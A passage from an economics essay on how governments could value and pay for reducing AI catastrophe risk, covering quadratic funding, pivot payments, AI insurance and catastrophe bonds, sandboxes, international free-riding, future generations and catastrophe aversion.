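To find their best request, each person has to predict everyone else's. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which each person does the best they can given the others' requests. People might reach it by revising their requests over several rounds, but Green and colleagues warn that they could try to mislead each other along the way.

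### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2019, uses voluntary donations instead of reports. If person i gives cᵢ to a project, a matching fund tops up the donations until the project has

F = (Σ√cᵢ)².

The fund adds nothing when one person gives $100, but it adds $9,900 when 100 people give $1 each, bringing the project's total to $10,000.

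The square roots lead to the Samuelson rule. Let Vᵢ(F) be what the project is worth to person i when it has F dollars. One more dollar from this person raises F by Σ√cⱼ/√cᵢ dollars, so they give until Vᵢ′(F) × Σ√cⱼ/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/Σ√cⱼ. These fractions add up to 1 across everyone, which is the cost of one more dollar of funding.

Freitas and Maldonado's *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* describes quadratic funding as efficient when people know each other's preferences. The calculation also ignores the taxes needed to fund the match. For a $100 billion safety programme that benefits 340 million people equally, each person would give less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. Donations would total $294, and taxpayers would provide the rest. If everyone gave a whole cent, the formula would set total funding at more than $1,100 trillion.

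Real matching funds are limited. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, Pasquini (2020) found that the matching money on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other projects, runs out early in each round. Gitcoin is still the largest test of quadratic funding. Its *Quadratic Funding* page lists a total of more than $60 million for over 3,700 projects so far.

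### Collusion

All these rules assume that people act separately. If Dana and Eric agree to report $1,000 each, the fast pace wins easily and neither report changes the result on its own, so neither of them pays anything. The fast pace would win even if it cost Fay $600. Green and Laffont (1979) examined this kind of group manipulation in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*. Tideman and Tullock calculate that when people are choosing how much of a public good to buy, each coalition member's gain rises roughly with the square of the coalition's size, but they suspect that most voting methods are easier to distort.

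A few AI companies could coordinate far more easily than millions of citizens. But quadratic funding is vulnerable even with many donors, because one person can pretend to be many. Someone who splits $100 equally among 100 fake accounts gets a match of $9,900. Projects can also bribe real donors. If a project secretly returns $2 for every $1 donated, both sides profit from the match.

Gitcoin has added identity checks and reduced the match for donors who appear to coordinate. It has also tried secret donations, so that donors cannot prove to a briber how they gave. *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu's Second Set of QF Rounds* found mixed results comparing a secret round with a public one. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* finds that no method is clearly best after six years of such experiments. One variant reduced the influence of dominant groups by 20 to 30 percent, but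 secret donations remain too awkward for large groups.

### Do people see that honesty pays?

In the first careful laboratory test of the pivot payment, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac gave the members of five- and ten-person groups different values for a project and explained the rule. Only about 10 percent of the reports were honest, and 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value. Kawagoe and Mori later found that giving people a table of what they would earn from each combination of reports raised the share of honest reports from 16 to 47 percent.

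A false report often costs nothing, as when Dana says $500 instead of $50, so people may never learn that honesty is safer. Cason and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs of players. When the choice was yes or no, both players were honest in half of the pairs. When the players chose an amount instead, so that every lie had a cost, 81 percent were honest.

In *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, Healy (2005) compared five rules in repeated games. The VCG rule gave the most efficient results. Under it, about half the decisions were honest, and most of the rest were lies that didn't affect the person's earnings. Behaviour under the Groves-Ledyard rule settled close to its equilibrium. A related rule by Mark Walker, which is also efficient in theory, was so unstable that people often finished with less than they started with.

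*The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) compared the pivot payment with simple donations in an experiment. Two players could buy a project for 20 that was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other. If both report honestly under the pivot rule, the project goes ahead and each pays 10. The first player then loses 1, and the second owes a pivot payment of 1, which wastes half of the total gain of 2. In the published version, donations gave more efficient outcomes and left fewer players worse off, but the two rules did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right decision.

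These players knew each other's values, and either could stop the project by refusing to give. Donations would work much worse among millions of strangers. Healy's players knew only their own preferences, which makes that result more relevant to a large population, but each group had just five members.

### When lives are at stake

The standard proofs assume quasilinear utility, in which wealth doesn't affect what a person would pay. This is a reasonable approximation for a park, but avoiding even a 1 percent risk of death is worth more to an American than a year's GDP per person.

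For large risks, it is no longer clear which amount people should report. Someone with γ = 2 and a consumption of $40,000 would give up $15,000 a year to remove a 10 percent risk, but would want an extra $80,000 a year to accept it. If everyone were like this and the fast pace would bring developers $30,000 a year per person, the fast pace would be chosen if people reported the first amount but not if they reported the second.

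With two options, the pivot rule makes it best for people to report the most they would pay, because they can only pay to change the outcome the others want. Tideman and Tullock write that each voter has an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". This means nobody has a right to safety. Even if the reports are honest, their sum doesn't show whether the winners could compensate the losers.

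Even honest reporting can be difficult when there are more than two options. Tideman and Tullock imagine a voter who would pay $22 to move from option C to option B and $32 to move from B to A, but only $50 to move from C to A, because paying for the first step leaves less money for the second. The two steps add up to $54, so giving each option a single dollar value can't reproduce all three amounts. Asking about each pair separately can lead to a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

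Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, adds that the pivot payment could bankrupt people because it ignores what they can afford. A charge that people can't pay is also a weak deterrent to exaggeration. Suppose the fast pace is worth $10 trillion to everyone else. A frightened person with $50,000 could report a loss of $11 trillion, stop the fast pace and then fail to pay the $10 trillion charge. If one person in 100,000 were willing to do this, that would be 80,000 people worldwide.

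Green and colleagues allow people to report any number. A government could instead require a deposit, so that nobody could report more than they could pay. This would keep a single person from deciding for everyone, but it would also give the rich more say. It would also limit the reports of people who truthfully say that no amount of money would persuade them to accept a large risk.

Everyone else would have little reason to think hard about their answer. Tideman and Tullock expect ill-informed voting because one report is so unlikely to change the outcome. This is a serious weakness when the change in risk is already hard to picture.

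### Insurance and bonds for AI

Proposals for AI mostly avoid asking the public. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a compulsory government insurance programme for companies that train AI models above a certain size. A company would pay a fee for each training run based on the estimated risk. Trout contrasts this with the American scheme for nuclear power, where fees depended on a plant's maximum output and gave operators no reason to run it more carefully.

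Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They are paid more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Respondents who expect most others to be honest can then expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

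Developers would have a reason to understate the risk because their fees would depend on the survey's estimate of it. Trout proposes leaving a company's own estimate out of the calculation of its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent experts, and fining collusion heavily. But the survey would measure only how dangerous experts think AI is. A government agency would put a value on the harm, so the fee would reflect the public's tolerance of risk only through that official figure.

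The fee for a training run that added one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe would be $340 billion, counting Americans alone and before subtracting any benefit the public gets from the AI. Trout also concedes that no government could pay out after an existential catastrophe. For that risk, the programme would work as a tax rather than as insurance, and its value would come from making companies more careful.

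The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding, with developers choosing the projects. Developers would have some reason to choose well, because they would value research that lowered their fees, and correct fees would reflect the danger to everyone. But with so few donors, collusion would be easy. If five companies each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million. If they agreed to do this for one favoured project at each company, every company would spend $5 million and get $25 million.

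AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a fund and receive a high yearly payment from an AI company. If the company's AI caused a specified kind of disaster, the fund would pay the victims. Companies with better safety ratings would pay investors less.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a yearly payment of 10 to 14 percent. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold $350 million to $500 million. At $10 million per statistical life, even the larger sum would cover only 50 deaths. Doubling the charge for a careless company would cost it another $10 million a year, which is little compared with the rewards for winning the AI race.

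AI Frontiers argues that the bonds would also make extinction less likely by raising safety standards, and suggests that a lack of buyers would indicate a higher risk than developers assume. But investors have no reason to worry about losing money in a catastrophe that they expect would kill them. The price of the bonds would therefore reflect disasters that investors expect to survive, making it a poor guide to extinction risk.

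### Taxes, hidden beliefs and testing

A tax on harm can fail even if the company could pay it in full. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer and society disagree about how dangerous a new AI is, and only the developer knows what it believes. Suppose society expects a release to bring $60 billion in benefits and $100 billion in harm, while the developer expects only $30 billion in harm. If the developer receives the benefits and must pay for the actual harm, it expects to make $30 billion and goes ahead. A developer that expects no harm would ignore the tax.

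The government could instead charge in advance for the harm society expects. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this is not enough either, because an optimistic developer underestimates how much the harm will affect the developer itself and overestimates how well early trials will go. The right tax would have to correct both errors, so it would be higher for optimists, who would then pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

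The paper proposes a sandbox, a compulsory trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator either approves the AI or orders the company to withdraw it. In the model, this produces the best outcome even if nobody else knows the developer's beliefs, because the regulator controls the number of users directly. An unusual tax that confiscated the revenue from any other choice would have the same effect, so the failure applies to ordinary taxes with a fixed rate per user.

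Guerreiro and colleagues compare their sandbox to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 before any wider release. They also liken it to the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, whereas they say the United States relies more on liability after harm occurs.

The sandbox suits harms that grow with the number of users and stop when the company withdraws the product. Fraud and political manipulation may fit that description, but an AI capable of killing everyone might do so during the trial, or before it had any users. If a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the economic model is to allow it when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and otherwise to forbid it. To compare them, the regulator still needs to estimate how much avoiding the risk is worth to everyone who would bear it.

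## All-or-nothing choices and people left out of the sum

A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't take it back. Such a release raises catastrophe risk in one jump, but the Samuelson rule applies to changes too small to alter anyone's marginal rate of substitution. The rule's result also depends on whose rates a government adds up, whether people care about others, and whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

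### Choices that come in one piece

For an all-or-nothing choice, the test has to compare total payments. Suppose that going ahead would raise the risk from p₀ to p₁ and person i's consumption from xᵢ to yᵢ. The most this person would pay for the change, bᵢ, satisfies

(1 − p₁)uᵢ(yᵢ − bᵢ) = (1 − p₀)uᵢ(xᵢ).

If the change makes person i worse off, bᵢ is negative and its size is the compensation they need. Going ahead is worthwhile if Σbᵢ is positive, because those who gain could then pay those who lose and still be better off.

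Multiplying today's marginal rate by the size of the jump gives a different answer, because the rate rises along the way as people become richer and less likely to survive. The table shows how much consumption would have to rise for the bold group A and the cautious group B to accept a one-time risk, if both start with equal consumption and no risk. As before, the two-group figures extend Jones's model and don't come from any paper.

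| Added risk | Estimate from today's marginal rate | Group A needs | Group B needs | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 42% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | 147% |
| 14% | 84% | 166% | 4,200% | 2,200% |
| 15% | 90% | 188% | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The marginal estimate is accurate enough at a 1 percent risk. At 10 percent, an AI that doubled everyone's consumption would pass under the marginal estimate, although group A would barely gain and group B would need three times its present consumption to accept the risk. An AI that multiplied consumption by 2.5 would pass the proper test. Each member of A could then pay a member of B $21,000 a year, and both would prefer the result to having no AI.

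No payment can make a 15 percent risk acceptable to B, so at that risk the sum of payments rules out going ahead, even if B is a single person.

The result reverses if developers may go ahead unless someone pays them to stop. Suppose the AI would multiply consumption by 20 at a 15 percent risk. Each member of B would pay at most about $3,400 a year to stop it, because B would also be giving up the chance of great wealth. Each member of A would want about $168,000 a year to do without the AI. B therefore can't afford to stop the AI, even though A couldn't afford to buy B's consent when starting it required that consent.

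### Stopping too soon

Even when developers can move in small steps, a test based only on the next step can lead them to stop at the wrong point. In a society where everyone belongs to group B, the marginal test would stop Jones's AI after 4.5 years, when expected utility is 6.08. Suppose that ten years of AI would produce a medical breakthrough that halves the ordinary death rate and so makes the life ahead worth a third more. Expected utility after ten years would be 8.0 with the breakthrough and 6.0 without it. Each year between 4.5 and ten looks like a mistake on its own, but running the AI for all ten is better than stopping at 4.5 if the chance of the breakthrough is more than about 4 percent.

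The marginal rule can find each local peak, but finding the highest one requires comparing totals. This problem and the failure of a constant Lindahl price both arise when preferences or technology are non-convex.

The danger itself may also rise and then fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is. The chance that humanity survives forever is e^(−X), where X is the total of the yearly risks over all future time. If technology stays at a dangerous level, the risk continues every year, X grows without limit, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Humanity can survive forever only by reaching technology that makes the yearly risk fall towards zero.

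Suppose, for example, that the dangerous stage lasts 20 years, carries a risk of 1 percent a year, and is followed by safety. The total risk is 18 percent. Passing through the stage twice as fast would cut it to just under 10 percent, while stopping halfway and staying there would raise it to 63 percent within a century.

In Jones's model, by contrast, the danger ends when people switch the AI off. The right model depends on whether the danger comes from having the technology or from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if each new experiment carries its own risk, speeding up only makes the same risks come sooner, while stopping avoids the later ones.

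Their argument for speed also depends on safety technology accelerating along with everything else. In one of their examples, safety technology improves on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Arguments for slowing AI so that safety research can catch up are about this case.

### Counting only one country

A government usually adds up only what its own citizens would give up. Let Mₕ be that sum for country h and M the sum for the whole world. If the country keeps all the growth from its AI, its government will accept more risk as long as each unit of risk brings growth worth more than Mₕ. The world as a whole should accept it only if the growth is worth more than M. The shortfall is

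M − Mₕ = the total of Mⱼ over every other country j.

By the OECD's values of a statistical life, an added risk of one in 10,000 costs Americans about $290 billion and the whole world about $2.2 trillion. A US government that ignored foreigners would therefore accept the risk for a gain of $300 billion, about a seventh of the risk's cost to the whole world.

The shortfall is smaller if foreigners share the growth. If an AI brought them enough growth to make up for the danger to them, a government that ignored them would leave out a gain as large as the loss. If it brought them even more, that government would be too cautious.

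Suppose there are two countries, North and South. Cutting risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $300 billion to North's people and $100 billion to South's. In each country, the cost of a further cut starts near zero and rises by $100 billion for every hundredth that country has already cut. Acting alone, North stops at three hundredths and South at one. Together they value each hundredth at $400 billion, so each should continue to four hundredths.

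| Arrangement | Total cut (hundredths of a point) | North's net gain | South's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country acts alone | 4 | $750 billion | $350 billion |
| Efficient cuts, each country pays its own costs | 8 | $1,600 billion | $0 |
| Efficient cuts, North pays three quarters of all costs | 8 | $1,200 billion | $400 billion |

The efficient cuts double the reduction in risk, but South would refuse them unless North helped to pay. Sharing the cost in proportion to the benefit makes both better off.

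Each would still have a reason to break the agreement. If South went back to a cut of one, it would avoid $750 billion in costs and lose safety worth only $300 billion to its people. If North went back to three, it would avoid $350 billion in costs and also lose $300 billion worth of safety. The Australian Treasury lecture predicts the same free-riding among real governments, each hoping that others will pay for safer laboratories and stronger AI safeguards.

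One country's caution can make the other slightly less cautious, because marginal rates fall as the risk falls. If North's efforts lowered the common risk from 10 to 5 percent, South's marginal rate would fall by about 5 percent.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. On their cautious assumptions, the reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans. This is less than the measure costs, so the United States shouldn't pay for it alone, but it should join a coalition of countries to fund it.

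### People who don't exist yet

Future people can't vote, answer a survey or pay anyone to be careful. The Australian Treasury lecture calls human extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it have not been born.

Shulman and Thornley base their case for more spending on the benefits to people alive today. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume these would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. An American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that, since a global catastrophe might kill only 5 billion of 9 billion people. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for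 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

These inputs are conservative, except perhaps the most important one, the cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine many possible versions of the world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a reasonable judgement, but it's still a guess. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one chance in 65,000.

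Whether to count future people depends partly on a dispute in ethics. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, a future with more good lives is better, so extinction destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and extinction is not worse for people who never come to exist.

On the total view, if 100 people would live in the future for every person alive today, and each counted equally, a cut in risk of one in 10,000 would be worth about $218 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion. Discounting future lives shrinks this figure quickly but has strange consequences. The lecture points out that at 5 percent a year, one life today would outweigh 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

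Whether counting future people favours caution depends on the choice. If the choice is between using an AI and giving up its growth forever, future people share both the growth and the danger. Adding people who gain and lose in the same proportions doesn't change the result of Jones's stopping rule. Counting future people makes a large difference when the choice is between AI now and safer AI later. With a ten-year delay, people alive today would lose ten years of growth, and some would die waiting for a cure. Someone who might be born a century from now would lose almost nothing and would have a better chance of being born.

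Leaving future people out therefore matters little for cheap precautions, which pass the test either way. It can change the result for expensive ones. In the corrected baseline of Jones's spending model, for example, the best budget is above zero only if future generations have some weight.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the extra precautions would add little safety. The most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each new measure has less danger left to remove. In their illustration, two measures against engineered pathogens would each cut a 1 percent risk by half a percentage point if used alone, but the second cuts it by only a quarter of a point once the first is in place. This argument is weaker for AI if research can't make it safe and only a long delay would help, because such a delay could remove most of the danger but also impose large losses on people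 alive today.

### Concern for other people

So far, the sum includes only what people would give up for their own safety. Many would also pay to protect others, but adding those payments can count the same benefit twice.

Suppose Gwen and Hal would each give up $100 for their own share of a safety measure and another $50 because it protects the other. The measure costs $250. If each pays $125 for $100 worth of safety, each is $25 worse off and also cares that the other has lost $25. The measure therefore leaves both worse off, even though the four amounts add up to $300, which is more than it costs. Including Gwen's $50 in the sum counts Hal's safety as a benefit to her but leaves out his bill, which she also cares about. The same is true of Hal's $50.

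The derivation of the Samuelson rule explains why concern of this kind drops out. Suppose each person's welfare is their own expected utility, U, plus a fraction a of the other's. A planner who gives the two people weights λ₁ and λ₂ then maximizes

λ₁(U₁ + aU₂) + λ₂(U₂ + aU₁) = (λ₁ + aλ₂)U₁ + (λ₂ + aλ₁)U₂.

This kind of altruism changes only the weights, which disappear from the rule. Theodore Bergstrom proved in 1982 that it leaves the efficient amount of safety spending the same as for selfish people.

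The result depends on people caring about everything that matters to others, including their money. The economist Michael Jones-Lee studied a narrower, more paternalistic concern, in which people want others to be safe but don't mind how much those others pay for it. A mother may want her grown son to wear a helmet even if he'd rather spend the money on something else. If Gwen and Hal care about each other in this way, the extra $50 belongs in the sum. Each pays $125 for safety worth $150 to them, so both are satisfied.

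Real concern for others is probably a mixture of the two kinds, so the right amount to add is somewhere between none and all of it. Researchers can't separate the two by asking only what people would pay to protect others. They would also have to ask whether respondents would still want the measure if the others had to pay their share.

The same reasoning applies between countries. If a world sum already includes what Kenyans would give up for their own safety, adding what Americans would pay out of general concern for Kenyans counts the same benefit twice. A sum for the United States alone leaves Kenyans out, so American concern for them should count in full if Kenyans pay nothing towards the measure.

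Shulman and Thornley make this argument for future people, who won't have to pay for what the present generation builds. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. The US Justice Department set a precedent when, in assessing a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. The argument works less well for slowing AI, because future people would bear part of the cost if the slowdown permanently reduced growth.

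### Is extinction worse than its expected deaths?

A 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 10 percent of people both mean 800 million expected deaths and a 10 percent chance of dying for each person. Jones's model treats the two alike because whether a person would die alone or with everyone else makes no difference in the model.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines a catastrophe-averse person as someone who, for the same expected number of deaths, prefers the deaths to be less bunched. Such a person would choose the certain loss of 10 percent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is neutral about bunching because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life.

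Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review found the opposite of catastrophe aversion. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. But the answers depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78 percent of people preferred to gamble with 600 lives when the question described the outcomes as deaths, but 72 percent preferred the certain result when it described the same outcomes as lives saved.

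Fairness may explain some of these choices. In another study's scenario, a public health officer with limited serum could leave each of 100 islanders with a 10 percent risk of death, or leave half with a 5 percent risk and half with 15 percent. Expected deaths were ten either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks, although this makes very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely.

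People may also prefer to share a fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four planes has a hidden defect. Each member has the same chance of dying whether they fly together or split up, but if they fly together and crash, hardly anyone will be left to grieve. Likewise, extinction would leave no mourners, unlike the death of a tenth of humanity, which would leave billions.

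Another objection is that catastrophe aversion can lead a government to choose what every person at risk would reject. Suppose it must choose between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of a random 10.1 percent of people. A catastrophe-averse government might choose the second, although it raises everyone's risk of dying and kills 8 million more people in expectation.

The best argument on the other side is that a society can recover from losing a tenth of its people but not from losing all of them. If 100 future people would follow each person alive today, a 10 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 81 billion lives, including people who would never be born. The certain death of a tenth of humanity might mean a loss of little more than 800 million. The surveys about trains and islands don't test this argument, because some people survive in every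 scenario.

People do seem to see a difference between extinction and near-extinction when they think about it. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

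Some writers give extra weight to larger catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich report that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give priority to a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths over the certain death of 200 people, though the expected toll is the same. The judge Richard Posner used a value of $28 million per life, partly to reflect the horror of extinction, and put the benefit of preventing it at $336 quadrillion for a population of 12 billion. Regulators in several European countries limit how often industrial accidents of each size may happen. A limit that requires accidents to be 100 times rarer if they kill ten times as many people in effect weights each accident by the square of the number of deaths. By that standard, the 10 percent chance of extinction would be ten times as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits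 have little basis in theory.

It is better to count the reasons for giving large numbers of deaths extra weight directly than to choose a multiplier. The sum can include future lives, if they matter, and any extra amount people alive today would pay for humanity to continue. Also adding a general penalty for large numbers of deaths would count the same loss twice.

### Why a large population doesn't dilute the risk

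Governments sometimes ignore the riskiness of a public project and consider only its expected return. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave a famous justification for this in a 1970 theorem. As Gallagher and Snow summarize it, as more people share a project's risk, each person's burden becomes small, and so does the total cost of the risk to society.

The total shrinks because the cost of a risk to one person rises with the square of its size. Suppose a project's return typically misses its expected value by σ dollars, up or down, and n taxpayers share the result equally. Each would pay about ½A(σ/n)² to avoid the uncertainty, where A measures how much they dislike gambling with money. Multiplying by n gives a total of

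½Aσ²/n,

which falls towards zero as n grows. For people with γ = 2 and a consumption of $40,000, A is 2/40,000. If σ is $100 million, the risk costs 10,000 taxpayers $2,500 each, or $25 million in all. It costs a million taxpayers 25 cents each, or $250,000 in all.

Catastrophe risk isn't divided among people in this way. If each person faces the full uncertainty σ whatever the size of the population, each would pay ½Aσ² to avoid it, and n people would together pay n times that. If each person would pay $2,500, the total is $25 million for 10,000 people and $2.5 billion for a million.

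The economist Anthony Fisher raised this objection in a 1973 reply to Arrow and Lind about environmental harm, which often reaches everyone in full. In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees trace the problem to the theorem's proof, which requires each person's share of the project to shrink roughly in proportion as the population grows. That can't happen with a pure public good or a public bad.

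The theorem also requires a project's results to be independent of people's other income. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* likewise restricts the theorem to benefits unrelated to the risks of the economy as a whole. A catastrophe that ends the economy does not meet this condition.

Pooling many separate risks, as insurers do, fails too, because extinction would happen either to everyone or to no one. An insurer can predict roughly how many of a million houses will burn down in a year because most fires are independent of each other. Chichilnisky (1999), in *The economics of global environmental risks*, notes that this kind of pooling works best for many small, independent risks, while some environmental events affect great numbers of people in the same way.

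The theorem does apply to the money a government spends on safety. Suppose a programme for 340 million people is equally likely to cost nothing or $200 billion. Each taxpayer would pay only about $2 to remove the uncertainty, or $735 million in all, so the government can treat the programme as costing a certain $100 billion. It can't ignore the danger the programme is meant to reduce, because each person bears all of that danger.
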